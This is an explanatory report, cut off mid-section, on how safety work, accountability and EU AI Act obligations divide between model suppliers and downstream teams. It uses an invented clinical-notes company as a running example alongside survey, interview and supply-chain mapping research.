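# How safety and oversight work changes when teams depend on externally built models

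## What a team gives up and keeps when it uses someone else's model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour comes from billions of internal numbers, called weights, and few organisations have the computing power, data and specialist staff to set them. Most organisations that want a model therefore rent one, download one, or buy software that includes one. The supplier is the organisation that builds or serves the model. The downstream team is the people who build, evaluate or govern a system around it, and a supplied model is one they did not train.

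*AI Adoption Research*, a survey commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives an idea of how common this is. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, leaving out health, education and public administration. Of the 598 that used language AI, 71% had bought external software or a ready-to-use system, 9% had paid an outside developer, and 14% had developed something in-house. The 14% includes firms that adapted existing software, so the share that built their own model is probably much smaller. "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own," a very small retail firm told the interviewers. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023, and found that free-to-use and purchased software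 were the most common ways of getting it.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of externally built models as part of a long-running move towards specialisation and outsourcing, and as a sign of a healthy industry. That may be right, but the practice conflicts with how safety engineers usually work. In safety-critical industries, a team normally assures a machine-learning system through its whole life, from data collection to model testing. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on language models in cars, points out that a team deploying someone else's language model has minimal control over how the supplier developed, trained and tested it, and little access to its technical specifications.

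### From model to product

The supplier first trains a model on a very large body of text until it can continue text well. At that stage, it will continue a request for a poison about as readily as a request for a recipe. The supplier then does safety training, using examples and ratings of good and bad answers to make the model follow instructions and refuse certain requests. A host, which may or may not be the supplier, runs the model's weights on servers and gives customers an endpoint, the network address where the model answers queries.

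Hosting can change what the customer receives. The endpoint for Palmyra x6, a commercial model, automatically puts a system message (standing instructions that the model processes before the user's words) in front of every query. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes the supplier's test of the model on 500 prompts that experts had written to elicit dangerous answers. A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's outputs, graded the replies. The safety score was 67.0 with the system message and 55.4 without it. These are the supplier's own figures on a single benchmark. Still, anyone running the same weights without the message would have a noticeably less cautious system.

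The downstream team writes instructions for the model's task. It often adds retrieval, a program that looks up relevant documents and pastes them into the query, and it may connect tools that let the model act on other software, for example to book an appointment or write to a database. The team also adds filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Users supply their own questions, files and preferences.

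Larkfield Notes, a company invented for this example, sells doctors an assistant that drafts clinical notes. The assistant transcribes the recording of a consultation, retrieves the patient's medication list and recent letters, and adds two pages of instructions written by Larkfield's clinical safety lead. It sends all of this to a closed model, meaning that the supplier keeps the weights and customers can only query it. The model returns a draft, Larkfield's filter checks it for other patients' names and numbers, and the doctor edits and signs it.

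Suppose a draft leaves out a penicillin allergy. The retrieval program may have missed the entry, the instructions may have overemphasized brevity, or the filter may have deleted the line. Larkfield can inspect each of those parts. But the supplier may also have updated the model last week, the host may have changed a system message, or the model may tend to drop details from the middle of long inputs. Larkfield can't check these causes directly and can only make inferences about them by sending more queries.

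Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can typically see and control only the components it manages, and that typically nobody sees them all. They add that the whole system can fail even when no component is broken. In their example, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a workplace support chatbot. A database supplies recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a purchased classifier labels the combination a mental health crisis, an open model writes a crisis response, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. An audit that checked each component separately could easily pass them all.

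### How many organisations stand behind a product

Larkfield deals directly with perhaps two outside firms, the model's supplier and its host. Those firms have suppliers of their own. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to chart the whole network of organisations. They started from 36 large model suppliers, ran automated web searches for each month from November 2022 to October 2026, and collected over 13,000 news articles, press releases, company blogs and similar documents. A language model then extracted every relationship between two organisations that the documents described. The result holds about 9,700 distinct actors. A stricter version, which among other things drops any actor with fewer than three appearances, has 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. (A pair that keeps appearing in the news adds a new link each month, so there are fewer pairs than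 links.)

Some of the supply chains are indirect. On the map, IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. A client of IBM might therefore depend on OpenAI without having a contract with it. Counting only links in which one organisation supplies another, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI and 1,019 are within two steps downstream of Google. These figures show how far a single supplier's decision could reach. They indicate only indirectly how many firms one product depends on, and Cen and colleagues give no count of that.

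The researchers acknowledge gaps in the map. It omits private deals, relies mostly on English sources, and is most detailed around the 36 starting companies, so a firm of Larkfield's size would very likely be missing. About 80% of the monthly links rest on a single document, and press releases can exaggerate. Fabrication by the language model seems to be a smaller problem. When the researchers checked 50 random relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, four had sources they could not check, and one had the wrong status (an established relationship recorded as proposed).

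*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the datasets, benchmarks, websites and other models that went into 15 model families, and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps back. OLMo 3, whose makers disclose an unusual amount about it, had 681 such ingredients. Its makers avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the licence, but prompts rewritten by a Llama model still entered several steps upstream. The maps for closed models were much smaller because their suppliers disclose less. Undisclosed dependencies can affect how a model behaves. Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude 4 repeated falsehoods generated by Claude 3 after Claude 3's outputs got into the training data, a cause that only the supplier was in a position to find.

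### Three ways of obtaining a model

Larkfield has query access, which means it can only send inputs and read outputs. If it downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines, it would have weight access, which means it could inspect and run the model's internal numbers directly. It still usually wouldn't have a record of how those numbers were produced, because most open models come without their training data or training code, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). The doctors who use Larkfield's product have taken the remaining option, which is to buy software with a model built in.

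The table shows what a team usually gives up and keeps under each route. Its entries are based on the rule that a party sees and controls what it manages, but a particular contract can give the team more or less than is listed.

| | Query a closed model | Download an open-weight model and run it | Buy software with a model inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team can see | Its own inputs and the outputs; its own instructions, retrieval, tools and filters; whatever the supplier publishes about the model | All of that, plus the weights and the model's internal activity; usually not the training data | The finished output and the vendor's documents; sometimes not even which model is inside |
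| What the team can change | Everything it added around the model, and the choice of model; not the weights or the supplier's own safeguards | Everything around the model, the weights themselves, the safeguards and the date of any update | The settings that the vendor offers, the data that staff enter, and the working rules for staff |
| What the team can log | Every query and answer, and each step in its own components; nothing on the supplier's side | Every step from input to output, including internal activity | What staff enter and accept; the steps in between only if the vendor hands over records |

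The middle column applies only to a team that hosts the model itself. If Larkfield used an open-weight model through someone else's endpoint, most of the left-hand column would apply instead, though Larkfield could still download the published weights and study them separately. Neumann and Singh make a similar point about products built on open models, where the software around the weights can stay opaque.

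More control also means more work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a supplier can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of queries, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The supplier can do none of these things for a downloaded copy. The paper uses the list to argue against releasing the weights of the most capable systems, but these are also the jobs a team takes on when it downloads a model, because nobody else will do them.

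### Who the downstream teams are

Product teams such as Larkfield's are the most obvious users of someone else's model, but public and regulated bodies such as hospitals, banks and government departments also buy AI. A vendor usually stands between these bodies and the model, but they still answer to patients, customers or a regulator for what the system does. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations from upstream to downstream and placed US federal agencies and the US military near the downstream end. In finance, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that third parties had implemented about a third of AI uses. That figure is ageing, and the two regulators are repeating the survey, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

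Safety teams at AI laboratories also depend on outside suppliers, though this is easier to overlook because a laboratory holds the weights of its own model and can look at anything inside it. The supply-chain map shows the data company Scale AI labelling training data for OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Cen and colleagues place sellers of tooling and evaluations around the model builders. A safety team that buys a test from such a firm knows less about the test than about its own model. It may not know, for instance, how the firm wrote the questions or who scored the answers.

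### Which safety tasks move

A team that builds its own model chooses the training data, decides what the model should refuse, tests it, monitors it in use, repairs it and eventually retires it. When a team uses a supplied model, it divides these tasks with the supplier, and the division is not clear-cut.

The supplier takes over almost all control of the training data. Larkfield cannot find out whether the model was trained on notes in its own country's format, let alone correct the balance. A team with an open-weight model can train it further on its own data, but cannot change the original data. Larkfield and the supplier share control over refusals. Larkfield can add restrictions through its instructions and filters, but it cannot reliably remove one. If the model refuses to summarise a consultation about an overdose, Larkfield can do little more than reword the request or pick another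 model.

The supplier tests the model and publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Larkfield must test the product, because the supplier has never seen its retrieval program or its templates. Applying the supplier's results to the product requires evidence transfer, the argument that a test result from one configuration still holds for a different one. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), which includes clinical documentation among its twelve example settings, separates risks that start partly in the model, such as unreliable reasoning, from risks that the product introduces, such as a workflow that stops halfway. A system card may provide relevant evidence about the first kind of risk but provides none about the second.

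The supplier and the team using its model can each monitor things the other cannot see. The supplier of a hosted model sees traffic from all its customers and may spot a pattern of abuse that no single customer could. Only Larkfield sees which drafts doctors correct. The team also keeps control over what the model is allowed to access and change. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), on AI systems that operate a computer for their user, warns that careful training may not be enough to make a deployment with broad permissions safe. If Larkfield let its assistant write straight into the patient record without a signature, Larkfield would be responsible for that decision and its risks, however good the model was.

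The loss of control is greatest in repair, at least for closed models. Larkfield can work around a fault with a new instruction or an extra check, or report it and wait, but it cannot retrain the model. Larkfield may stop using the model whenever it likes, but the supplier may also retire the model on a date that suits the supplier.

A team that uses someone else's model takes on some tasks that a team with its own model would hardly need. It has to compare models and suppliers from the outside. It has to notice when the model changes, which calls for version pinning (fixing the exact model version that the product calls, so that updates do not arrive unannounced) and regression tests, a fixed set of cases that the team reruns after every change to see whether behaviour has become worse. It also needs a plan for when the model becomes unavailable, and it has to write a safety argument for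 a system whose central part it cannot look inside.

Other industries make that last job easier. The maker of a component for cars or railway signalling supplies a document that states the conditions under which the component is safe to use, and the buyer builds on it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI suppliers do the same. In the trial behind that recommendation, an integrator called RobotCorp could make only limited use of a model developer's safety case when building its own. Companies in that position have to design their own controls and prove them sufficient, which the trial showed to be difficult. Larkfield also cannot tell from the model's documentation which of these jobs its supplier expects it to do, because, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation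 Models* observes, model cards (the short descriptions released with a model) can pass on information but cannot allocate responsibility between supplier and buyer.

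## How engineers see their responsibility for parts they did not build

If the documents that come with a model don't settle who does which safety job, a lot depends on what people think their job is. Programmers tend to have a view of this that comes from how they build software. Since the 1970s they have split large programs into modules, self-contained parts that exchange information through an agreed interface. Someone who writes one module needs to know what the neighbouring module accepts and returns, but can ignore how it works inside. This is called information hiding, and it lets many people work on a program that none of them understands completely.

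A supplied model is a module in this sense. Larkfield Notes, the invented company whose assistant drafts clinical notes, sends text to an endpoint and gets text back. The engineer who writes that code can do it well without knowing anything about how the supplier trained the model. Engineers who don't need to know how a part works can easily come to feel that they aren't answerable for what it does, though the technique doesn't require this. If a draft leaves out a penicillin allergy, Larkfield's engineer can truthfully say that the code sent the right record and displayed the reply, and an engineer at the supplier can truthfully say that nobody there had heard of Larkfield's templates.

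### The top, middle and bottom of the chain

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They were employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, along with four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. Their jobs included machine-learning engineer, research scientist, system integrator and project manager, and all but one of them were men. The paper appeared shortly before ChatGPT, so its examples come from computer vision, translation and speech recognition rather than today's language models.

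The participants readily agreed that AI systems could do harm, but they almost always thought someone outside their team should deal with it.

People at the top of the chain, who make general-purpose methods and tools, seemed to find the possible uses too many to think about. One researcher who had developed a procedure for making models more accurate could think of no worrying use for it beyond the ways people can abuse machine learning in general. Another participant compared himself to someone who sells pipe-making equipment to a customer who then makes gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said.

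An engineer in the middle of the chain had assembled translation demonstrations from existing open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because he hadn't built it. He also didn't check the translations for bias, because he thought people would look at the speed and accuracy figures and that any engineer who reused his work would already know about bias. He believed final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Widder and Nafus point out that he had some choice about which framework to use and whether to vet it. They also say he didn't seem to be making excuses and spoke as if he were stating facts.

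The participant who came closest to building a finished product was a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality services for defence clients. As one might expect, he accepted more responsibility than the others. His company vetted its customers, and he worried about flaws in the code. But he was glad that programme managers dealt with the clients, and he wanted to be in fewer of those conversations himself. His product ran on Facebook's Oculus headsets and reached customers through Facebook's platform. He built on Facebook's technology even though he did not trust the company, and said "we're kind of putting our foundation on sand".

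The interviews also show that the person assigned a task is not always the one with the relevant knowledge. A user-experience researcher who talked to customers said that engineers usually filled in the ethics assessments, although he might have had more to contribute. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machine worked, so he couldn't judge the limitations of his own images. Some teams had contractors do the paperwork, including writing model cards. This matters downstream because a model card may be the only account of a model that a buyer gets.

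The same people sometimes did act on a sense of duty. One engineer realised from a prospective client's training videos that a project described as "object tracking" would monitor garment workers through shifts of about fifteen hours. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. Another team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds faces, into facial recognition, which identifies whose they are. The engineers' sense of duty seems to depend on whether they happen to see what their part is for, and on whether anyone has given them time to look. "This is not part of the work," one participant said of responsible AI, since nobody above him had asked for it.

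### When reputation stands in for a check

A team that does not see examining a supplier's model as its job still has to decide whether to use it. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) studied how people make that decision about large language models (LLMs) in *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*. They interviewed 71 practitioners at 12 private organisations, including ten legal and risk specialists, five AI governance staff, nine product managers, fifteen AI researchers and engineers, and twelve people who researched or designed the user experience. Forty-eight of the 71 worked for just two companies that supply LLM-based services. Only 19 were customers, mostly in banking, insurance, pharmaceuticals, consulting and hardware, so much of what the study reports about buyers comes from people who sell to them.

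Two thirds of the customer organisations expressed distrust of LLM-based services, and those in regulated industries worried about privacy and errors. Customers were often reassured by things that had little to do with the model. A solution engineer at a customer organisation said they would not have been comfortable with a supplier's new language model without their long relationship with the supplier, which began with a quite different kind of software. Five product managers found it comforting that another company trusted the service or its supplier, or used any LLM-based service at all. One of the five trusted their own employer to investigate the model and believed that the employer trusted the supplier, so it is possible that none of them had tested the model.

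During the interview, a product manager at another customer noticed that their company trusted whatever the supplier made. The supplier had earned that trust over many years, partly by inviting the company to working sessions. "Maybe it should be a 'trust but verify' situation," the manager said.

A good reputation is some evidence. A supplier with a long record of fixing faults quickly will probably go on doing so. But the record covers the supplier's conduct, and perhaps its older products, so it is very little help in judging whether this model drops allergies from long inputs.

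Suppliers also trust their customers to take on some responsibilities. A customer-support employee at one supplier described early-access programmes, in which customers try out a service that still has more faults than usual. Someone should explain the limitations to each tester, but the supplier's staff had no time to do so in the sessions, so they trusted the customer to do it and did not check. A product manager at a supplier said that people generally assume a problem belongs to someone further along, and "the problem gets kicked down the line, and is never addressed".

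Trust can also go out of date. An AI researcher told Balayn and colleagues that some product managers and customers did not realise how often the parts of a service change, so they did not reconsider their opinion of it after an update. By contrast, three developers who knew about the changes distrusted the service all the time.

Some people relied on things they did not trust at all. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to competing interests and a lack of alternatives, though their examples mainly concern employees and suppliers. Thirteen employees of suppliers distrusted their employers because of ethical shortcomings in their LLM-based services, but stayed because they needed the job. An AI governance officer wanted the company to do more than meet the legal minimum, but accepted that it had to ship quickly to keep its customers. A buyer with few models to choose from is plausibly in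 a similar position. The clearest example of this is the virtual-reality developer in Widder and Nafus's study, who distrusted the platform he had built his product on.

An older panel suggests that checks tend to be missing when companies buy AI products. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI at Risk* asked 18 experts whether companies' responsible AI programmes effectively address the risks of third-party tools. Half agreed, but some of them were describing what such programmes ought to do. Although Philip Dawson of Armilla AI agreed, he said that many companies buy AI products without any assessment tailored to them, because they lack the staff, the expertise or a policy requiring one.

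### The accountability horizon

A conscientious engineer at Larkfield would still have trouble finding out what lies behind the endpoint. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what an organisation can see its accountability horizon. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those organisations deal with, but it may be unable to find out who is involved beyond that. By accountability they mean an arrangement in which someone has to explain their conduct to another party, such as a regulator, who can impose consequences.

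Larkfield depends most directly on the model's supplier and its host, and then perhaps on the cloud company whose servers the host rents. It probably doesn't know which firm labelled the training data or which older model's outputs ended up in that data. The supplier, in turn, knows that Larkfield is a customer but may not know that tired doctors sign Larkfield's drafts at the end of a shift.

This makes risk assessment difficult, because it needs both kinds of knowledge. To estimate how likely a missing allergy is to hurt someone, an assessor has to know how often the model drops details and how often doctors fail to notice. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no single organisation knows enough about both production and use, or controls enough of both, to assess the risks reliably. They also say that governance built on risk management is arguably unsuited to such chains. That seems too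 strong for a product like Larkfield's, because the company can measure omissions in its own drafts without knowing their cause and can watch what doctors do with the drafts. Their argument is stronger for faults that rarely show up in tests, because an assessor who knew how the supplier trained the model would know what to look for.

Cobbe and colleagues derived the horizon from how cloud services work and did not measure how far any real company can see. The mapping studies are consistent with the idea but don't test it. For example, Hong and colleagues traced some models' dependencies nine steps back, but a map built from public documents doesn't show what the companies on it know about one another.

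*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation using an AI system may be unaware of risks that arose upstream. A supplier may know of a risk and keep it confidential. A supplier may not know that it has created one. Or the risk may come from combining several parties' technologies and appear only when the whole system is in use. Better disclosure would help with the first problem. In the other two cases, nobody upstream could tell Larkfield about the risk, so the only way to find it is to study the assembled product.

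Cobbe and colleagues suggest a few ways to see more of the supply chain, such as tracking how data flows between companies, or having suppliers ask customers who they are and what they intend to do, as banks do. They expect modest results because customer checks let suppliers see only a step or two further along the chain, which keeps changing as companies update models and swap services.

### Product managers look upwards

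Within a company, engineers often assume that such decisions belong to the product manager, who sets a product's priorities and coordinates the people who build it. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers whether they agreed. They interviewed 25, all in the United States and four fifths in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants.

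The interviewees mostly saw themselves as upholding standards set by others, not as gatekeepers. They thought serious decisions belonged to senior management or a specialist ethics or compliance team. Smith and colleagues ask where this deferral ends if engineers look to product managers, who look to their own superiors. A company's official principles did not always help. When an interviewer asked one participant, whom the paper calls Danny, about his company's principles for responsible AI, he replied "Let's Google" and read out the search results.

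In the survey's most prominent finding, 232 of the 303 respondents (76.57%) named a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like as a challenge they or their team had faced in using generative AI responsibly. This figure measures reported uncertainty about a concept, not how many product managers think someone else is responsible or how many products lack an owner for safety. Just under half the respondents described themselves as product managers, and about a quarter worked in product marketing. The figure is also not specific to externally built models, because anyone who used a generative AI tool at work could take part, even if the tool was only a chatbot.

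The link to supplied models comes from the interviews, where participants said they could not judge what they were building on. One participant, called Jack, complained that almost none of the supposedly open models let him see what biases or values had gone into them.

Smith and colleagues also found that respondents whose organisations had formal policies on responsible AI were much more likely to report adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The paper reports a 14.44-fold increase, but this figure comes from a logistic regression, which compares odds, so the increase in likelihood is probably smaller. For instance, if 10% of teams without a policy did such testing, multiplying the odds by 14.44 would give about 62%, or six times as many. The association is still large, but it may not be causal, since a company that cares about safety is likely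 to both write policies and run tests. Actions that take little effort, such as asking about the data behind a model, depended less on whether the organisation rewarded them. For example, a product manager at Larkfield could write to the supplier with such a question, but probably could not commission an audit.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of such research, recommends defined roles, dedicated staff and a known route for raising concerns. It adds that third-party components make accountability more diffuse, especially for people such as end users, whose complaints must cross organisational and contractual boundaries before anything changes. If a doctor notices that the model keeps confusing two drug names, the complaint must first reach someone at Larkfield who recognises it as a fault in the model, and then someone at the supplier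 who can act on it.

### What interviews can establish about safety

Interviews are good evidence of what people believe, and here those beliefs are part of the problem. When a supplier's employee says that nobody checks whether testers know a service's limitations, that supplier probably doesn't check this. The interview doesn't show whether the customers explained the limitations anyway, or whether any tester was harmed.

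None of these studies counted accidents, harmful outputs or missed defects, or compared products with and without a clear owner for safety. A team that disclaims all responsibility could still ship a safe product because the supplier did its work well, and a conscientious team could ship a dangerous one. Interview counts are also poor estimates of how common something is. Nearly all of the thirteen distrustful employees came from two companies, so we can't infer from them what share of the industry feels that way.

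The results could be biased in either direction. Smith and colleagues recruited some interviewees through others, and acknowledge that this may have attracted people unusually interested in responsible AI, so a wider sample might look worse. Their study also received funding from Google, and three of the five authors on Balayn's paper work for ServiceNow, which sells LLM-based services. Neither tie discredits the results, which are unflattering to the industry, but the ServiceNow connection helps explain why suppliers' staff are so prominent in that paper's sample.

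This research includes few people who approve purchases or sign off risks. Balayn and colleagues interviewed fifteen people in governance, legal and risk roles, but say they did not interview contract managers or developers of the underlying models. *No One to Blame* (2026) draws on 27 expert interviews, and its participants include engineers and specialists in AI auditing, regulation and governance. However, several of those specialists work at universities and study such decisions rather than make them. Smith and colleagues suggest that researchers observe a few organisations from the inside. It would be even more informative to take known faults in products built on supplied models and trace who could have caught each one and whether they thought it was their job.

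### The case for dividing the work

There is a good argument that the engineers in these studies are mostly right. The man who makes pipe-making equipment cannot know what all his customers' customers will do. If he tried to assess every use, he would do it badly and have less time to make sure his own equipment was sound. A radiographer knows far more about X-ray machines than a student programmer does. Specialisation lets each party look after what it understands. Modular design encourages specialisation, and Widder and Nafus cite studies in which modular software needed fewer repairs and was easier to repair. They call the evidence mixed, though, because splitting a program into too many small parts can cause errors where the parts meet.

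Some proposals for governing AI accept the division and try to make it explicit. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives the testing of a model before release to its developers and independent auditors, asks vendors to provide attestations for pre-trained models, and leaves monitoring in use to operators and governance teams. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would allocate responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Under that rule Larkfield would answer for its templates and its review step, and the supplier for a tendency to drop details that it knew about and did not mention. (How the law actually divides these duties is another matter.)

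Widder and Nafus criticise ethics checklists for assuming that every engineer can see the whole system. They draw on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea of located accountability, which asks people to answer for what they can see and influence from where they stand, including their dealings with whoever comes before and after them. Both sides therefore agree that no engineer can foresee everything, but they differ over whether it is enough for each party to take care of its own part. It is not enough when a risk arises outside any single part. The workplace chatbot described by Neumann and Singh turned a complaint about deadlines into a formal mental health report, although each of its components worked as intended. A list that assigns duties by component will omit failures like this unless somebody adds them.

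Widder and Nafus describe three possible responses. The mildest keeps the modules and improves the documentation. A model card would accompany the model, each team that handled it would add what it had learned, and a manager with authority over several teams would decide who fills in which part. Companies could adopt this easily because it would not change how they work, but for the same reason it would not capture anything that people are unwilling to put in writing.

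A more ambitious approach strengthens the connections between companies. Customers would routinely ask suppliers whether the people in the training data had consented, or what the labellers earned, much as buyers of physical goods already question their suppliers. Contracts would back up the answers. The team that made its tools harder to use for facial recognition was doing something similar as a supplier, by limiting what its customers could easily do. It knew a determined customer could get round the obstacle but thought it was still worth having.

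The most radical response is to stop using general-purpose parts and build each system with the people who will use it. Widder and Nafus give the example of a patient intake form for community healthcare workers in North Carolina. Its developers met with the workers weekly for 19 months, then every two weeks for another six months. Larkfield cannot obtain a language model this way, but it could design its templates and review screen with the doctors, who would probably tell it things about allergies and long medication lists that no supplier knows.

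Balayn and colleagues also suggest that a customer who cannot verify a model could stop trying to trust its performance and rely instead on the supplier's duty to keep testing and correcting the service after deployment. This works only if the supplier accepts that duty, and Larkfield is in a weak position to insist. Cobbe and colleagues observe that a large supplier depends very little on any one customer and that smaller customers usually get a standard contract. Larkfield can still ask who tests for omissions after each update and whom to call when a doctor reports one. If the supplier does not answer, Larkfield should assume that nobody upstream is doing this work and assign it to someone on its own staff.

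## Who must answer for a fault in law and by contract

If a patient is harmed because a draft left out an allergy, lawyers will ask what the law required of each company and what the companies had promised each other. Who the engineers thought was responsible for checking the draft will matter little. Suppose Larkfield sells its assistant in the European Union, where the main statute is the AI Act of 2024.

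The Act assigns duties by legal role. A provider develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The Act also distinguishes a model from a system built around it, so the supplier is the provider of the model and Larkfield is the provider of the system. A clinic that buys the assistant is a deployer. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the roles more finely, with separate categories for companies that fine-tune a model and companies that integrate it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's roles suggest.

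### What a model supplier has to disclose

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the supplier's basic duties. They apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's rough test is whether a model can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. The duties almost certainly apply to Larkfield's supplier.

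The supplier has to write two sets of documents. The first is for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, if it requests them. This set covers how the supplier trained and tested the model and includes the evaluation results. The second is for companies like Larkfield, and must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that suppliers must provide this second set proactively, so Larkfield should not have to ask.

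The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, size and licence, the longest input it accepts, and what a customer needs to integrate it. Suppliers must also describe the training and testing data, including its source and how they selected it. Some of this would help Larkfield. The maximum input length shows whether a long patient record will fit, and the data description might show whether the data included clinical notes.

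The minimum list does not include test results or known faults. The AI Office can demand the evaluation results, but Larkfield can't. If the supplier knows that its model drops details from long inputs, the general duty to explain limitations arguably requires it to say so. But that duty is subject to trade secret protection, and Larkfield can't tell what the supplier has held back.

Updates raise a similar problem. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) treats everything the supplier does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life. The supplier must keep the documents current throughout, but neither Article 53 nor Annex XII entitles Larkfield to advance warning of a change.

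Suppliers of open-source models don't have to write either set of documents unless the model is in the Act's top class, models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. However, many models that people call open would not qualify for the exemption. According to the guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its licence limits use to research or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. A team that downloads a model under such a licence can still expect documentation from the supplier.

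### When a buyer becomes the provider

The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessor's approval under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

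The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out when somebody else takes over as provider. A company does so if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a hospital might buy a general office chatbot and use it to decide which emergency patients to see first. The hospital would then replace the chatbot's seller as the provider of that particular system, which would now be high-risk.

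The seller would still have to help. A 2026 amendment spells out that this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, which is considerably more than Annex XII guarantees. But the seller owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and careful sellers will presumably do so in their terms.

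Larkfield, by contrast, bought a model and built the system itself, so it was the provider from the start. If its system is high-risk, Larkfield and the model's supplier must make a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help Larkfield needs to comply. The amended text explicitly covers AI models. It exempts the makers of free and open-source tools, but not those of general-purpose models. Read literally, the text requires a team that downloads an open model for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever published it, and it is hard to see how that would work for a model with thousands of anonymous downloaders.

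### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties of model suppliers were already in force, and the Commission's FAQ gives their dates.

| Date | What applies from then |
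|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Suppliers that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market must meet Article 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Suppliers of models already on the market before August 2025 must comply too |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Article 25, for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for products and safety components under Annex I |

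So in October 2026, Larkfield is entitled to the Annex XII information for a recent model, but it cannot yet require a written agreement under Article 25.

Providers of systems that are on the market before the high-risk duties begin can also keep selling the same type of system without meeting the new requirements until they significantly change its design. The recital that explains this does not say whether an update to the supplied model counts as such a change. If it does, a supplier could end Larkfield's exemption by updating its model.

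### Larkfield with the model as supplied

Larkfield sends text to the supplier's endpoint and does not change the model's weights. Under the guidelines, the supplier is responsible for the model and Larkfield for the system. Larkfield's obligations depend largely on whether the system is high-risk.

It is unclear whether a tool that drafts clinical notes counts as high-risk under the Act. EU medical-device law is on the Annex I list, so the classification depends on whether the assistant is a medical device and needs an outside assessor. A product that only transcribes and rearranges what people said has a better case for not being a medical device than one that suggests a diagnosis. The 2026 amendments exclude systems that serve only convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, but still include any system whose failure would endanger health. A note that omits a penicillin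 allergy could certainly do that. Larkfield needs a specialist's opinion on this question before it works on any other part of the Act.

If the assistant is high-risk, Larkfield will probably have to comply by August 2028 and would use the written agreement to get information. If it isn't, Larkfield avoids most of the paperwork but has no right to that agreement. It would still be entitled to the Annex XII information, which suppliers must give to anyone building an AI system on their model.

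Larkfield could also count as the provider of the model itself, even without changing the weights. Suppose the supplier offers its model only outside the EU and has clearly and unequivocally ruled out its use in EU products. If Larkfield integrates it anyway and sells the result in the EU, the Commission will treat Larkfield as the model's provider. Larkfield would then have to document the model's training without any inside knowledge of it.

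### Larkfield after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose Larkfield downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 100,000 of its own notes. The Commission regards a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

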